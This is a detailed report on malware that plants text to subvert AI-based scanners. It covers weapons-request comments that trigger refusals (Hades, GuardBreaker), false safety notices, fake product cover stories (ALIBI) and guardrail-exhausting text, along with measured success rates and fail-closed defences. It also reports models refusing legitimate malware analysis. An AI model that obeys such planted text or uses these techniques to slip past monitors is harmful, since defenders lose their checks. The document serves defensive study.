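The wording may have mattered too. The Hades comment that Raj examined was 99 lines long and combined requests for weapons with a claim that the safety rules were suspended. Guzmán Lorenzo's text covered the same general subject, but a filter may have rated it less serious. Nobody has published a test that puts both texts in the same file and gives it to the same model, so there is no direct evidence for this explanation.

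There is better evidence that the rest of the file matters. Guzmán Lorenzo put the weapons text in a harmless program, but JFrog's file contained working malware. Claude refused malware-like code in April, which suggests that the malware could have contributed to the blocks. Those refusals don't show how much it contributed, and Claude's response to obfuscated versions varied.

JFrog's request to determine whether a suspicious file was malicious may also have contributed. In the April study, Claude was more likely to refuse a job presented as security work, though that comparison didn't involve weapons text. The result shows that two people can give Claude similar material and get different results because they describe the task differently.

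An experiment with four files could separate most of these causes. Two would contain the same harmless program, one with the weapons text and one without it. The other two would contain the same malware, with and without the text. The researcher would give all four to each model with the same request, repeat every test many times, and record whether the model or a filter stopped the answer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that adding weapons text raises a model's block rate from 5% to 10% for harmless files and from 40% to 90% for malware. Guzmán Lorenzo's single test would probably find no block, while a test like JFrog's probably would, even with the same model and wording. The published results are compatible with the text having a larger effect on malware, but they don't establish it.

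The June results may also be out of date because, after JFrog's test, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier for Fable 5 to block a reported way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Blocked requests would go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in a later announcement about its biology safeguards that Fable 5 still passed requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.

These changes could help or hinder the worm. A stricter cybersecurity filter might block more malware analysis, while an automatic switch to another model might provide the missing verdict, but only if the second model and its own filters accepted the file. Only a retest of the same sample could show what happens now. The October study in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) covers four other malware families.

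### Intent and success

The attackers almost certainly meant the text for AI tools. It does nothing when the worm runs, it is addressed to a model, and it asks for things models are trained not to provide. Raj thought it might also clutter the part of the file that conventional scanners summarise, but any filler text would do that, so this doesn't explain the request for weapons.

The attackers also had AI tools in mind in other parts of the campaign. The worm searched for the keys to AI coding assistants and planted instructions in their settings. It also sent some traffic to a nonexistent address on Anthropic's API. According to Raj, this traffic could not deliver stolen data to the attackers because its key was invalid, but it could pass for ordinary use of Claude in a company that allowed such traffic.

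JFrog's test shows that the file could stop some general-purpose AI services from giving an answer. An operator would have been at risk if its scanner used one of those services and let packages through when it got no answer. Cohen did not report testing a commercial scanner or finding a company that had installed the worm after its scanner refused, so it is unclear whether the attackers achieved their aim.

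Raj's observations on 8 June suggest that the text did little to delay detection by specialists. Endor Labs reported the six bioinformatics packages to PyPI, which quarantined all of them within 30 minutes of publication. Raj doesn't say whether a language model helped detect them, but a scanner could have found obvious signs without one. For example, the attackers had uploaded the Python packages with Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, instead of the usual Python publishing software. JFrog caught its npm sample through signals that required no AI, including an installation script in a package that should have contained only type definitions.

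Socket reported that its own AI scanner identified malicious start-up code in a package called langchain-core-mcp. A reader commenting on a post by Schneier asked whether this meant the scanner had withstood the planted text. The published result can't show that, because Socket explains elsewhere in its own post that this package did not include the JavaScript file that contained the text.

The worm did infect people's computers, and Raj found that an attacker's GitHub account began receiving stolen data within 20 minutes of the six packages' publication. The account created 30 repositories in three and a half hours. But Python's standard installer doesn't use a language model to check packages for safety, so these victims may not have used an AI scanner. To show that the planted text let the worm in, an investigator would need a record of a scanner refusing to analyze the file and the software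 then approving it. None of the reports from Socket, StepSecurity, Endor Labs, JFrog or Zscaler includes such a record.

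## August to October 2026: a Russia-aligned group adopts it, and researchers measure its effect

At the end of August 2026, the Slovak security company ESET announced that UAC-0099, a hacking group aligned with Russia, had put a request for help with a nuclear weapon into a script it used against a target in Ukraine. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. UAC-0099 was the next attacker known to have planted trigger text after the makers of the Hades worm, which had attacked anyone who installed an infected package rather than a chosen target.

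### GuardBreaker

UAC-0099 usually attacks transport and energy organisations. It specialises in breaking into networks and has passed promising targets on to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*.

The group wrote the script in VBScript, a Windows scripting language whose programs are readable text. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a loader (a program that fetches more malware) that only UAC-0099 uses. Ukraine's computer emergency team had already warned about the group in July. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that the group was then spreading a new version of MATCHBOIL through a fake plugin for the text editor Notepad++.

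The group put the weapons request in a comment. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), it wanted a scanner's model to refuse the request before reaching the malicious code. ESET classes this as a very simple form of prompt injection, although the attack works only if the model declines the request.

ESET infers that UAC-0099 expected to find an AI system among the target's defences. It notes that in other recent attacks, the group's malware checked whether the computer was running IDA or Wireshark, which analysts use to take programs apart and to watch network traffic. These checks are good evidence that the group thinks about analysis, but they don't show whether it had the target's defenders or outside researchers in mind. IDA is more likely to be running on a malware researcher's computer than at a power company. The comment may likewise have been meant for the AI tools of researchers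 studying the script after the attack.

No product is known to have failed because of GuardBreaker. ESET describes the comment's purpose but names no scanner that it stopped. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) made the same point a week after the announcement. The closest evidence is JFrog's June test, but it used the much larger Hades file and had no control.

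Other malware authors have tried to prevent a verdict without using forbidden content. ESET mentions an npm package that repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once) before the model reached the malicious script. In June, *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described Mac malware that tries to make AI-assisted analysis show errors. A detector operator who prepares only for refusals could still let these files through.

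### Talos and its four malware families

Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, conducted the broadest survey of such malware. In October, Fetterman published the results for a category Talos calls "AI-analysis evasion", malware containing natural-language instructions intended to influence automated analysis. Talos had collected 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026 and sorted them into four families, named FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE.

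FRUITSHELL, the earliest, is a short script that opens a connection from the victim's computer so the attacker can control it. It is named after its variables, which have fruit names. In a two-line comment at the top, the author tells AI systems that the script is harmless and calculates prime numbers. Fetterman found no code in it that calculates primes.

Other attackers copied the comment. In the 15 months after someone first submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, Talos found the same words in nine other scripts by at least four authors, none of them versions of FRUITSHELL. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one evasion text, probably this one, to a named instructor who teaches simulated attacks.

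One of the places Fetterman found the comment was an advanced collection of scripts, so the copying was not confined to beginners. MANTLEMAZE also combines planted text with a more serious threat. *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026) reports that it exploits flaws in legitimate drivers to switch off a computer's security software from the core of the operating system. Planted text takes almost no effort to add, so an attacker may include it without relying on it.

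Fetterman's main result is that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Cadieux, who also works at Talos, gives the same figure for the techniques in general. Under Fetterman's narrower wording, 35% is closer to a maximum than an average.

Cadieux describes the 35% as the share of cases in which the text steered the AI's verdict, which is not a refusal rate. FRUITSHELL's comment tries to steer the verdict and contains nothing that safety rules forbid. Neither Hades nor GuardBreaker is among the four families. The figure therefore can't show how often a request for weapons would make a scanner refuse.

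Talos's search method is also more likely to find verdict steering than safety-policy triggering. Its search tool, CAIRN, uses information about files, such as readable text extracted by other tools, so it doesn't need to download or run the malware. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes up to 24 filters for finding candidates, one of which looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. FRUITSHELL's comment names its intended readers in the first line. The GuardBreaker request, as ESET quotes it, resembles something a person might type into a chatbot and mentions neither AI nor analysis, so this filter could easily miss it.

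### Whether planted text is always detectable

Fetterman argues that planted text is always detectable because it must be plain text. This would greatly help defenders, since malware authors can disguise almost everything else in a file.

A model can't react to text it can't read, but the text only has to be readable when it reaches the model. Some models can read faint writing in a screenshot that a text search wouldn't find. In the April tests, Claude decoded obfuscated code by itself. A detector may also decode or unpack a file before sending it to the model. A defender who searches only the original file could therefore miss text that the model reads.

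Talos's samples can't show how often this happens, because Talos found them by searching for readable text. Malware that carried planted text in any other form was less likely to be in the collection.

The second part is weaker, because visible text isn't always recognisable as an attack. Defenders can find a copied comment with a simple search, as with the nine scripts that reused FRUITSHELL's words. But a forbidden request can be about any of several subjects, in any language, and a search broad enough to cover them all would also flag harmless files, as Shire and Kim's list of injection phrases did.

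Some planted text contains no instruction or forbidden request. The TabooRAG documents were ordinary prose, and a September study of compiled malware used text that resembled product information.

Cadieux makes a more cautious claim, that plain text gives defenders a "highly stable detection surface", and advises security teams to treat commands addressed to analysis systems as suspicious. This advice is sound because few legitimate programs contain such commands, but finding none isn't evidence that a file is safe.

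### Cloudflare's test of false safety notices

Attackers have tried verdict steering for longer than they have tried provoking refusals, and researchers have measured it better. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a malware prototype with a planted instruction for AI tools. The instruction failed against the models the researchers tried. In May 2026, IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* reported on phishing emails padded with hidden harmless text, including a sportswear newsletter and a whole romance novel. Sublime had counted a few dozen cases in one week but had not seen the trick work.

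Cloudflare (2026) ran the largest experiment. The company lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its servers. In March 2026, its threat researchers were investigating a surge in scripts that relayed internet traffic through those servers when they found a Worker containing thousands of repetitive lines in several languages, all assuring AI systems that the code was safe.

To test whether such notices worked, the researchers added varying numbers of them at random places in the code of 100 Workers they knew to be malicious or abusive. They then asked seven models to judge the results, making 18,400 API calls in total. Cloudflare doesn't name the models and divides them only into "frontier" models and faster, cheaper ones.

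Without notices, the models detected 67.3% of the Workers on average. When notices made up less than 1% of the file, detection fell to 53.3%. When they made up more than 25%, detection rose to 99%, because the models treated so many assurances as a sign of fraud. In an earlier round, which used short pieces of code with the notices at the top, the notices had mostly seemed to backfire.

File size probably explains part of this pattern. Cloudflare found that models caught nearly all malicious Workers smaller than 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, whatever notices they contained. The same 2,000 characters of planted text make up 2% of a 100-kilobyte file but less than 0.1% of a 3-megabyte one. The group with less than 1% planted text would therefore contain more of the large files that models missed anyway, and the group with more than 25% would contain mostly small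 ones. Detection could differ between the groups even if the notices had no effect.

Results for individual models avoid most of this problem because they compare the same Workers with and without notices. One of the cheaper models detected 90% without notices and 67% with as few as 20. Another's detection rate rose to 91% with 1,000 notices. One frontier model's rate hardly changed with small numbers of notices, but rose from 67% to 76% with 1,000. The notices can evidently mislead some models, but an attacker who doesn't know which model will read the file can't be sure they will help.

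The language of the notices also affected the results. Russian notices raised one model's detection rate by 14 percentage points, and two of the frontier models treated notices in Chinese and Arabic as more suspicious than those in English. Notices in these languages are therefore riskier for an attacker, but the effect is also a fault in the detector, which could treat a harmless program as suspicious because its comments are in Russian.

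Cloudflare excluded malformed replies from its results, which is reasonable in a study of wrong verdicts. But a refusal is usually a malformed reply, so the study would have discarded the outcome that trigger text is meant to produce.

Cloudflare's models missed about a third of malicious Workers without planted notices. If a tester counted every miss as a success for the attacker, notices that did nothing would appear to work in 33% of runs. The share of Talos's 35% that the planted text caused depends on how often the same models would have misjudged the same malware without that text.

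### ALIBI and the false cover story

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) at 78ResearchLab in Seoul gave models an innocent explanation for what they saw in malware, a less crude approach than telling them that the file is harmless. The researchers added a small section of text, which never runs, to compiled malware. The text identified the program as part of a legitimate security product. Such products do many things that malware does, such as watching other programs and starting up with the computer, so this explanation made the suspicious evidence look normal.

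The models did not see the malware's code. Software first extracted facts about each file, including the system functions it uses and any readable text, and passed them to the model as structured data. The model then chose one of four verdicts, which the researchers rank by the response each would cause:

benign < unknown < suspicious < malicious

The researchers started with 50 malicious Windows programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of the unmodified files as malicious, and the main test used those 35, with one request per file. The strict success rate is the share whose verdict changed from malicious to benign. A softer rate counts every file that received any verdict below malicious. The counts in the table were calculated from these rates and the average drop in rank.

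| Model | Benign | Unknown | Suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 3 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

The cover story fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 of the 35 files. When the researchers instead planted an ordinary instruction to change the verdict, Gemini called none of the 35 benign. So a plausible cover story can still fool a model that resists planted instructions.

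GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never classified a file as benign. Claude often flagged the story itself as suspicious, since real products rarely contain text defending their behaviour. Both models still gave many files a verdict below malicious, which could move them down an analyst's queue.

The cover story may not have caused all of those lower verdicts. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 files because Gemini had classified them as malicious, and the other two models may have rated some of them lower even without the story. The researchers also report nine files that GPT-5.5 Pro classified as suspicious both with and without it.

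After the change, Gemini classified 16 of 40 malicious Linux programs as benign, while the other models again classified none as benign. Many of the 40 were built to take over routers and similar devices and didn't look much like a security product, so the story was less convincing.

Choi and colleagues also tested a defensive prompt on Gemini. The prompt said that an attacker controls the text in a file and that any claim a program makes about itself needs checking. Benign verdicts fell from 29 of 35 to 15 of 35. The researchers conclude that software should verify such claims before the model sees them, for example by checking a program's digital signature, but they did not build or test such a system.

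Every file in the main test received one of the four verdicts, so none of the three providers' filters seems to have blocked the analysis. In JFrog's test, Claude gave no answer on the Hades file. The ALIBI files contained no forbidden requests, and the models received a list of facts rather than working malicious code. Either difference could explain why the analysis went ahead.

### Whether a refusal or a false benign verdict helps an attacker more

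A false benign verdict works against any detector whose operator trusts it. A refusal gets malware through only if the detector fails open. Suppose that out of all the files carrying some planted text, a share *b* gets a benign verdict and a share *n* gets no verdict. If the detector lets through a share *q* of the files it couldn't judge, the share that gets past it is

*b* + *q* × *n*

If a detector fails open, *q* is 1, and a refusal helps the attacker as much as a benign verdict. If it fails closed, *q* is 0, and the attacker gains only the delay and extra work that the refusal causes.

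Suppose *b* is 35%, Talos's figure for verdict steering, and trigger text makes a detector refuse 60% of files. Trigger text then gets more malware through than verdict steering if the detector releases more than about 58% of the files it can't judge. Koide and colleagues measured a 15.9% failure rate for trigger text on GPT-5 with a simple prompt. At that rate, trigger text would get less malware through than verdict steering even if the detector released every file it couldn't judge. These rates come from different models and materials, so the example shows only how the comparison works.

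Whether trigger text helps an attacker depends as much on the model as on the rule for missing verdicts. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a cover story got a benign verdict for most files, so an attacker would have had little reason to provoke a refusal. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 gave no benign verdicts in the same test. An attacker facing one of those models might do better with trigger text, which only has to make the model refuse, without convincing it of anything false.

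Choi and colleagues rank "unknown" as closer to benign than "suspicious" is, because an analyst takes no immediate action when a model abstains. This reasoning fits a detector that ignores missing verdicts. If the operator instead sends every file without a verdict to a person, "unknown" belongs next to "suspicious", and an abstention is much less useful to the attacker.

A false benign verdict is also harder to notice than a refusal. It looks like thousands of other clean results, and an analyst who reads it may close the case. A refusal leaves an error or an odd reply in the record, and anyone who opens the file will find a request for weapons that doesn't belong in a script, so the attacker is counting on nobody looking. A cover story like ALIBI's is harder to spot because real programs also contain company names and product descriptions.

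However, a refusal can do wider damage than a benign verdict, which normally lets through only the file that received it. A refusal can prevent the model from analyzing later files in the same conversation, cause the defender to lose access to the model, or overload the review queue.

An attacker can't easily use one file both to get the request blocked and to get a false verdict from the model. If a filter blocks the request, the model gives no verdict. A request for a nuclear weapon would also make any cover story in the same file much less believable to the model.

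Attackers seem to have preferred false verdicts so far, since most of the planted text that Sublime saw in emails was meant to get a benign verdict, as was FRUITSHELL's much-copied comment. UAC-0099 and whoever wrote the Hades text may have judged that current models are too hard to fool, or may have added something that took little effort and might help. Their use of text meant to provoke refusals is not evidence that it works better.

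## What a detection pipeline should do when the model refuses

An operator can't stop attackers from planting text and has limited control over its provider's filters, but it controls the software around the model. Security companies and researchers have proposed seven types of defence that change that software. Most are sensible, but hardly anyone has tested them against text that makes the model refuse. Nearly all the experiments used text meant to produce a false verdict instead.

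| Defence | Refusals it can help with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record a refusal as no verdict | All | Advice only |
| Mark the file as untrusted data | Trained refusals | Tests on false verdicts; one test on trigger text, as part of a larger defence |
| Remove comments or known trigger text | All, if the software finds the text | Tests on planted instructions and false claims |
| Analyse the file in parts | Refusals that one part of the file causes | No test on refusals |
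| Try a second model | Refusals specific to one model or provider | One informal comparison |
| Run static rules and sandboxes on every file | All | Static rules have caught malware with trigger text |
| Treat planted text as evidence of malice | All | Has caught real malware; tests on false verdicts |

### Recording a refusal as no verdict

The easiest defence is to change the code that reads the model's reply so that it accepts only complete, correctly formatted replies containing a permitted value. Anything else counts as no verdict, and the file goes to another check. For that check, Cohen suggests static analysis, a sandbox (an isolated computer where a suspicious program can run safely) or review by a person. Olejnik would label the file "assessment incomplete" and retry with a method that doesn't use a language model.

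According to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), ESET similarly advises companies to find out what their tool does when the model refuses or can't finish, and to treat a missing answer as a reason for further checks.

A strict format rule works for trained refusals and filters alike, because the software doesn't have to distinguish between them. It doesn't have to recognise an apology either, since an apology fails the rule in the same way as broken JSON. The list of phrases that Campbell and colleagues used to identify refusals matched human judgments only 80% of the time.

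The format should also include a third value, such as "not analysed", so that the model doesn't have to choose between "malicious" and "benign". The software should not treat that value as a level of risk, because it describes the scan and not the file. Choi and colleagues make the same point about the "unknown" category in their study.

Operators also need to notice when refusals become more common. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that*, an August 2026 newsletter, recommends comparing models partly by how often they give a usable answer. If operators kept measuring this after choosing a model, a sudden drop could reveal a wave of trigger text or a change in the provider's filter, neither of which would be obvious from one failed scan.

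### Why a prompt can't command a filter

Cohen also advises operators to put the file between clear boundaries and tell the model that everything inside is material to analyse, not a request. InjectDefuser did this with random markers. The model may then treat a request for forbidden help in the file as quoted text and continue the analysis.

A safety filter scores the operator's sentence about quoted material as text instead of following it as an instruction. If the filter examines the file on its own, its input doesn't include that sentence. The operator's wording may happen to change the score, as longer instructions apparently did for Grok's filter on Azure. But the provider decides what the filter measures and sets the threshold, and can change both at any time.

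The prompt has more influence over whether an output filter triggers, because it shapes what the model writes. An operator can ask for a one-word verdict to avoid triggering the filter, but then loses the explanation.

Careful instructions don't always work either. The most detailed test comes from Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), whose paper has the same name, *ALIBI*, as the one by Choi and colleagues. They studied detectors that look for security flaws in code. An attacking model wrote 125 programs, each with a real flaw, and added comments giving false reasons why the code was safe. It could read the detector's explanation and revise its comments for up to five rounds. The table shows how often the attacking model turned a correct detection into a verdict of "safe".

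| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Instruction to distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Instruction to judge the code first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100% |
| Separate first call without comments | 49.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
| Removal of unverifiable comments | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The instructions more than halved the attack's success on Vul-RAG when they only required the model to distrust comments, but they had little effect on the other three detectors. Those detectors often described the comment as untrusted but still treated its claim as true.

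The last row overstates how well removing comments works. Wu and Nita-Rotaru let the attacker revise its comments against the first three defences, but tested removal only on comments that the attacker had already finished. A determined attacker could probably find comments that survive removal.

The detectors used older or small models, including GPT-4o, and none of these figures measures refusals. Still, the separate first call could help against trigger text. If the software strips the comments before that call, text in a comment can't make the model refuse it. The operator then has a verdict on the code even if the second call, with the full file, returns nothing.

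A simple comment that the attacker never revised overturned only 3% to 17% of detections. The attacker had more success with revised comments, which were better written in several ways and also drew on the detector's explanations. An operator can make such attacks harder by not showing those explanations to people who submit code.

### Removing text before the call

The software can delete the trigger text before it builds the prompt, so that neither the model nor any filter receives it. Of the seven defences, only this one can prevent an input filter from reacting. Olejnik recommends it for reserved strings such as Anthropic's old test string, and it works equally well for trigger text that attackers copy word for word.

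Handling new wording requires a broader method, such as a program that deletes every comment. The Hades file that Raj examined and UAC-0099's script both had their weapons requests in comments, so this program would have removed both requests without having to interpret them.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru don't consider deleting every comment a workable defence, because other researchers have found that comments help models detect vulnerabilities. Deleting comments may hurt a malware detector less, since malware authors have little reason to write honest ones, but nobody seems to have measured this.

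Wu and Nita-Rotaru instead had a second language model decide which comments to delete. That is more precise, but the second model has to read the comments, so trigger text could make it refuse too. An operator who copies this design needs a rule for that case, such as deleting all the comments.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, built a selective tool that doesn't depend on a provider's model. It examines comments, text strings, names, and blocks of code that have little connection to the rest of the program. The first of its three checks looks for known injection phrases, invisible characters and similar oddities. The second uses a local model to find text that is statistically unusual. The third replaces one part of the code, *n*, with something neutral and measures how much the local model's answer changes:

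*s*(*n*) = JSD(π(*X*), π(*X* without *n*))

Here *X* is the full prompt and π is the set of probabilities the local model gives to the possible answers. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. A high score suggests the part was steering the answer. The tool removes the suspicious parts from the copy that goes to the main model and leaves the original unchanged.

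On three commercial models, the tool cut the success rate of planted text from 18–27% to 6–8%. Harmless code still compiled afterwards, but the share of solutions that passed their tests fell by about six percentage points on one set of programming problems.

Cheng and colleagues did not test refusals, and their third check may be poorly suited to them because a forbidden request could trigger the provider's filter without changing the local model's answer. The first two checks could also miss such a request, since it can be ordinary prose with no injection phrase.

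Removing text also can't help when the malware itself causes the refusal. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the inert text that Guzmán Lorenzo added to a program, but refused readable functions that behaved like malware. A detector can't delete those functions because they are the code it has to judge.

### Splitting the file

A detector can divide a file into segments and send each one in a new request. A refusal then leaves only that segment unanalyzed. Because a filter evaluates its whole input at once, as Cohen notes, splitting the file helps when the trigger text and the malicious code end up in different segments.

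*Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector that uses a model to check an input in segments. If the model labels any segment malicious, the software labels the whole input malicious. Otherwise, it labels the input safe. If the software can't read a reply from the model, it assigns a default verdict.

Unless that default is "malicious", a refused segment adds nothing to the count, and the input can be labelled safe even though the model never judged part of it. As a partial backstop, fixed rules also run over the whole text and can change the verdict, for example when they find indirect instructions for weapons. A security detector would need a stricter rule that calls a file benign only if the model judged every segment benign.

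With that rule, splitting produces more false alarms. If a model mistakenly refuses 0.3% of harmless segments, and these mistakes are independent, a harmless package of 20 segments has a 5.8% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.997²⁰), about 19 times the chance for a single request. Malicious code may also look harmless when a model is given only a piece of it, such as a function that reads a file but not the one that sends the contents away.

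Very large files may be worth splitting anyway. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) reports that models missed a few malicious lines in large amounts of harmless library code, even when the whole file fit in the context window. Cloudflare did not test whether splitting the files would help.

### Trying a second model

When one model refuses, the software can send the file to another with different filters. In JFrog's comparison, a local Qwen model identified the malware in a Shai-Hulud sample for which Claude gave no answer. A local model is a natural fallback because its input doesn't pass through a provider's filter, although its training may still make it refuse.

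The benefit of a second model depends on how often it refuses the same files as the first. If each refuses 70% of files with trigger text and the refusals are independent, both refuse 49%. If they refuse the same files, the second model adds nothing. The documents that Li and colleagues prepared for one model often blocked others, so an operator shouldn't assume that refusals are independent. A second model from the same provider is even less likely to help, because the two may share a filter.

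Raising the same model's reasoning setting isn't a dependable fallback either. Cisco Talos compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work and found that higher settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked answers. It advises teams to run a set of typical cases several times with their own prompts and tools. To test for refusals, the set should include files with trigger text.

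A second model may also be easier to fool than the first. If the operator accepts its benign verdicts without other checks, an attacker can make the stronger model refuse so that the weaker one judges the file. A malicious verdict from the second model is enough to block the file, but a benign one should count only if the other checks found nothing suspicious.

### Checks that can't refuse

Older security tools have no safety training, so a request for a weapon doesn't stop them. According to the Socket post that Schneier quotes, pattern matching, structural analysis and tests for the randomness typical of encrypted data still worked on the Hades file. Besides the installation script that exposed JFrog's sample, Cohen names two other signs, a command to run a large scrambled string as code and an unexpected dependency on Bun.

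Juraj Janosik, who heads AI at ESET, told Help Net Security that such layers may be cheaper, easier to set up and more reliable than complex models. ESET sells products with many layers, so it has an interest in saying this, but the Shai-Hulud samples support his claim about reliability.

Scrambled code can still defeat static rules, and malware that checks for signs of analysis, as UAC-0099's did, may do nothing harmful in a sandbox. Running both static rules and a sandbox on every file, not just after a refusal, also guards against false benign verdicts from the model, which would not otherwise trigger further checks.

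The planted text can itself be a sign of malware. Fetterman argues that operators should keep their AI tools but build them to treat text in a sample "as evidence, never as instruction". This approach has worked at least once. *Two years, 17K downloads*, by the security company Koi, describes an npm package that posed as an add-on for the code checker ESLint. The package contained a string, never used by the program, that was meant to assure AI models the code was legitimate. Koi's engine flagged the package because of that string.

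Leaving this judgement to the model that reads the file is risky. Large numbers of false safety notices made some of Cloudflare's models more suspicious, but a few notices were enough to mislead others. Trigger text may make the model refuse before it can report anything, so a separate program should do the search.

A program that detects planted text will also flag harmless files, such as security tools that include examples of attacks. If planted text alone led to an automatic ban, anyone could get a legitimate project banned by adding a comment that contains such text. It is safer to hold the file for further checks and treat the text as evidence against the file in those checks.

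### A worked example with 10,000 packages

A hypothetical example shows how these defences work together. A company scans 10,000 packages, of which 50 are malicious. Twenty of the malicious packages contain trigger text, which causes a refusal 70% of the time. The model also refuses 0.3% of the 9,950 harmless packages by mistake.

If the detector fails open, it lets in 14 malicious packages that the model never classified. If it fails closed, those 14 go to review along with about 30 harmless ones. At ten minutes each, the 44 reviews take a little over seven hours. Nearly a third of the reviewed packages are malicious, so the reviews are worth the time.

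Now the attacker publishes 2,000 harmless decoys that carry the same trigger text, and the company's detector scans those too. The model refuses 1,400 of them. The number of reviews is

*R* = *r*(*m* + *k*) + *f* × *h*

where *r* is the success rate of the trigger text, *m* the number of malicious packages that carry it, *k* the number of decoys, *f* the rate of mistaken refusals and *h* the number of ordinary harmless packages. The first term is now 1,414 and the second still about 30.

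| | Unjudged malicious packages let in | Reviews by people | Malicious share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 14 | 0 | – |
| Fail closed | 0 | 44 | 32% |
| Fail closed, with decoys | 0 | 1,444 | 1% |

At ten minutes for each decoy that causes a refusal, the reviews would take the defender about 240 hours, or 30 working days for one person. The attacker can produce the decoys automatically, and they do no damage when someone installs them.

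The company is safe only while the packages stay on hold. Developers who need one of the 30 harmless packages now wait behind hundreds of decoys, and they will press for exceptions. A tired reviewer who finds one malicious package in a hundred may start approving packages without much thought. Some companies might release packages automatically after a day or two, so the detector would still fail open, but after a delay.

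ESET warns of attacks that steer AI tools towards steps requiring human review, so as to exploit the delay. Cisco Talos makes a similar point about investigating ongoing attacks. If a model refuses and an analyst has to step in, the intruder gains time.

Automatic checks therefore have to come before human review. Suppose static rules and a sandbox settle 95% of the held packages correctly and pass the rest to reviewers, who then need 12 hours to check about 72 packages. The automatic checks need to be much more cautious about releasing a package than about blocking one, because every malicious package they release gets in. Even if they wrongly released one of the 14 malicious packages, the company would still be far better off than if it had failed open.

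If the decoys share their wording, a single text-search rule can find all 2,000, which reduces the work further. The company doesn't have to decide whether they are harmless, because it can leave them on hold until a developer asks for one, and probably nobody will. A public registry has less freedom to do this because it must treat every publisher fairly.

The order of the checks also affects the cost. Searching for known text costs almost nothing, while a sandbox has to run the program and a second model is billed for every token. It makes sense to run the checks in that order and have people review only the files that remain.

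### When the model runs out of time

A model can also fail to give a verdict because it never finishes. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails that check each action of an AI agent before the agent carries it out. The researchers planted text that imitated the layout of a safety analysis. The guardrails kept filling in the imitation, and across eight models they typically wrote 13 to 63 times as much as usual.

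In one experiment, an agent attempted ten tasks on a test shopping site while a guardrail checked each step. The researchers tried the attack without a time limit and then with a 30-second limit, after which the software either allowed or blocked the action.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Average time per step | Checks that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 s | 0 |
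| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 s | 5 |
| Attack, then allow | 6 of 10 | 22.3 s | 17 |
| Attack, then block | 3 of 10 | 57.5 s | 34 |

When the software failed open, allowing actions whose safety checks exceeded the time limit, the agent completed a purchase during which ten checks timed out. It entered the payment details and submitted the order without a safety review. When the software blocked such actions instead, it stopped 34 of the agent's 55 actions. The small differences in the number of tasks completed could be chance, since there were only ten tasks.

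Zhou and colleagues also write that a guardrail in a multi-agent system used up its output limit and passed malicious content it would normally block. This evidence is weaker because they give no count and elsewhere describe such an outcome only as plausible.

The usual remedies did little. A prompt injection filter gave the planted text a probability below 0.001 of being an injection, because it read like an ordinary safety analysis. The researchers say that more capable models can get stuck for longer, but their results are mixed. On the shopping site, GPT-4o mini slowed down by a factor of 27.6, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 slowed down by a factor of only 6.9.

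The attack also affected users who had nothing to do with the planted text. When several agents shared one guardrail, a single poisoned document occupied it for more than 12 minutes. The system completed 23.3% less work, and harmless agents waited about two minutes for their turn. In a shared malware scanner, one file could similarly hold up all the others.

When a model's scan times out, most security detectors can delay the decision, because a new package can usually wait while static rules and a sandbox examine it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that any fixed time limit lets the attacker either get past the guardrail or stop the agent, but this is too pessimistic for detectors that can wait, unlike an agent in the middle of a purchase, which has to proceed or stop. The detector should record a timeout as no verdict, just like a refusal, and give each file its own time limit so that one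 slow scan can't use up the time meant for others.

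## How strict safety filters should be when the user is a defender

An operator can make most of these changes alone, but the provider decides how easily its filter blocks a request. Providers tune their filters mainly to prevent misuse, and security researchers disagree about how much blocking of legitimate work is acceptable.

### Two kinds of error

A filter's false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through. Lowering the threshold, the score at which the filter blocks a request, catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. To reduce both rates at once, developers need a filter that better distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones.

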